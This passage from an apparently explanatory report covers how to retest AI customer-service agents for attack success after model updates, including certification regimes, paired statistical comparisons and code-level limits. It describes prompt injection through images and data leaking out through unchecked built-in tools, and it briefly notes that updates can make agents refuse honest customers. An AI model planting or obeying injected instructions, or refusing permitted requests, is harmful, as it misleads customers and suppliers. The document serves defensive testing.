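| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | A substantial modification | A new conformity assessment |

Under AIUC-1, a vendor lists the changes that need formal approval and names someone to approve each one (E004). AIUC counts the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, the addition or removal of guardrails, and changes to users' workflow among these. The vendor must test such a change internally before deploying it and assess any problems it finds (C002). This partly covers the period between quarterly tests. But the vendor runs these internal tests itself and wants the new version to go live. The public controls also don't require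 it to tell its customers or AIUC about a new model, though the certification contract may.

E004's example threshold, a 10% shift on the vendor's evaluations, is poorly suited to detecting an increase in successful attacks. If a prompt edit raised the attack success rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share of attacks that the agent resists would fall only from 99.5% to 98.5%. Even a change as large as the difference between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in the coding test would reduce that share by less than seven percentage points. A vendor should set a separate, much lower threshold for successful attacks.

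AIUC's list of material changes for the Board is considerably broader than the one in E004 of its own standard. It adds changes to retrieval sources, tools, permissions, memory, hosting and the customers the agent serves, as well as changes outside the system, such as a new kind of threat or a near miss. Under E004, a vendor could therefore open the help centre to customers' comments without treating this as a change that needs approval.

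AIUC argues for targeted reassessment, in which an institution works out what a change affects and reassesses only that. The practical case for this is strong because a first certificate takes roughly four to ten weeks, according to Fin, and Opus 5.5 came out less than nine weeks after Opus 5. A vendor that had to start again with every model might not finish before the next one appeared. It might also delay security fixes to avoid the cost of reassessment.

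But AIUC requires the institution to show which parts the change leaves unaffected. An engineer can do this for the refund tool's code by comparing two versions line by line, but not for a model, because training alters the weights throughout and no list of changes describes the effect on the agent's behaviour. A new model therefore needs the full range of attack tests, though with targeted retesting the supplier can still avoid another audit of its data retention policy.

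AIUC also suggests recording whether a system is approved, restricted, suspended or due for reassessment. If certifiers published this status, buyers could see when an agent was running on a model that no outside tester had yet attacked.

Under Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls, the developer submits an impact analysis that describes every change and its effect on security. The certification body then decides whether the changes are minor or major. If they are minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. The extension doesn't cover attacks discovered since the original evaluation, which require a reassessment. AIUC-1's quarterly tests handle new attacks better, because AIUC can add them to the tests even when the agent hasn't changed.

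The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand don't count as substantial modifications. A business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. The supplier's agent is probably not high-risk, but the supplier and its certifier could also plan for changes. They could agree in advance on a set of tests and a maximum acceptable rise in successful attacks, and the supplier could then adopt a new model as soon as it passes.

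### Designing a retest

A retest compares two configurations, so the tester first needs an exact record of both. For the supplier's agent, this would include:

- the model's fixed version name, its thinking setting, and any model that takes over some requests
- the system prompt and the filters' settings
- the date of the document copies, the embedding model and the list of people who can write to each source
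- the tools, their descriptions and the limits in their code
- the speech components, and whether the phone line uses a speech-to-speech model

If the supplier does not want to reveal its system prompt, it can record a hash instead, which is a short code calculated from the text. Editing even a single character changes the hash, so a buyer can check that the prompt is still the same without reading it.

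The same judge also has to score both tests. If a language model decides which attacks succeeded and its provider updates it between the tests, the attack success rate may change even though the agent has not. The tester can use a fixed version of the judge or have the new version rescore the old transcripts.

#### Rerunning old attacks in pairs

The tester should send every old attack to both the old version and the new one. Suppose 500 attacks produce these invented results:

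| | New version resisted | New version failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version resisted** | 480 | 12 |
| **Old version failed** | 3 | 5 |

The old version failed on eight of the 500 attacks (1.6%) and the new one on 17 (3.4%). If the tester had used a different set of 500 attacks for each version, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. When both versions face the same attacks, only the 15 attacks on which their results differ matter. The new version alone failed on 12 of these, and the old version alone failed on three. If the update had made no difference, each of the 15 would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only 3.5% of the time. Pairing gives stronger evidence from the same number of messages because it removes the differences between easy and difficult attacks.

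The tester should send each attack several times to both the old and new versions and compare the success rates. The supplier should run this comparison before the provider retires the old version.

Retesting an agent with only the attacks that worked last time gives a misleading result. If 100 attacks each have a 30% chance of success, about 30 will work on the first test. If the tester reruns those 30 on the unchanged agent, only about nine will work again, and it will look as though engineers had fixed most of the problem. The retest has to include the attacks that failed, which are also the only ones that can reveal a new failure.

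#### How many tests a comparison needs

To detect a rise from an old rate p₁ to a new rate p₂ with separate sets of tests, the approximate number of independent tests for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five.

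| Old rate | New rate | Tests for each version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | about 4,670 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | about 1,550 |
| 0.5% | 5% | about 200 |
| 5% | 15% | about 140 |

Detecting a small rise in the rate of successful attacks takes many tests, even when the rate triples. If it rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, a tester who ran 1,550 tests on each version would expect about eight successful attacks on the old one and 23 on the new one. Harvey's 3,000 tests, if spread evenly over its 73 categories of attack, would give about 41 per category. An agent that failed 1.5% of the time would pass all 41 more often than not.

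The numbers also apply only if the tests are independent. If the tester makes ten tries at each task, and the results are as correlated as in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5, detecting a rise from 0.5% to 1.5% takes about 6,400 tries on each version instead of 1,550. Using the same attacks on both versions can reduce the total by an amount that depends on how often their results differ.

A retest that finds no statistically significant rise in the attack success rate does not show that the new version is as safe as the old one. Suppose two of 500 independent attacks succeed against the old version and four of another 500 succeed against the new one. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of roughly 0.6 percentage points to a rise of roughly 1.4. If the supplier had decided beforehand to accept a rise of at most one point, this test would be too small to justify approving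 the update. If a certifier checks only whether a rise is statistically significant, vendors can pass more easily by running fewer tests.

#### Adding fresh attacks

The old attacks came from people or programs trying to beat the old version, and the new version may have weaknesses that nobody had reason to look for. For instance, the supplier's previous model might have been unable to process images, so an instruction inside a scanned letter never affected it. If the new model can read images, any customer who attaches one could plant an instruction in it, and none of the old attacks would reveal this weakness. Developers may also have trained the new model on attacks like those in the old set. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

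The tester therefore needs to give an adaptive attacker time with the new version. To compare the two versions fairly, the attacker should have the same number of tries and the same knowledge against each. If the budget is too small for that, the tester should spend most of the effort on the new version, because customers will be using it. The tester then adds successful new attacks to the old set for the next retest.

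Both parts of the retest also need honest customers, because an update can make an agent refuse more of them.

The supplier's own staff or its vendor can run the paired comparison before the update, without waiting for AIUC. This would be a good way to meet C002. If they send the results to the outside testers, the testers could spend their time on the fresh attacks, where independence and skill matter most.

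### Protections that survive a new model

Some protections hold after an update because they don't depend on what the model does. The refund tool's code rejects a $101 refund whichever model requests it. If retrieval searches only the logged-in customer's emails, a new model cannot quote another customer's. In a design like CaMeL, an instruction in an email still can't add a step to the plan, although a new planning model may write worse plans and complete fewer tasks.

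If an agent answers by voting over retrieved passages, the tester has to recalculate which questions are provably safe after the model changes. One corrupt passage can still change only one vote, but the new model may answer differently when it reads the honest passages, leaving a smaller majority. A smoothed classifier's guarantee also has to be recalculated, because it depends on how often noisy copies of an input get the winning answer.

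Even limits written in code still work after an update only if every action passes through them. New models often come with new connection software, and a provider may offer built-in tools, such as web browsing, that run on its own servers. If engineers switch one of these on during the update, the agent can send data out without the supplier's code checking it. The auditor should compare the full list of tools before and after the update. The supplier can also rerun the script of forbidden requests after every update, even those that seem minor.
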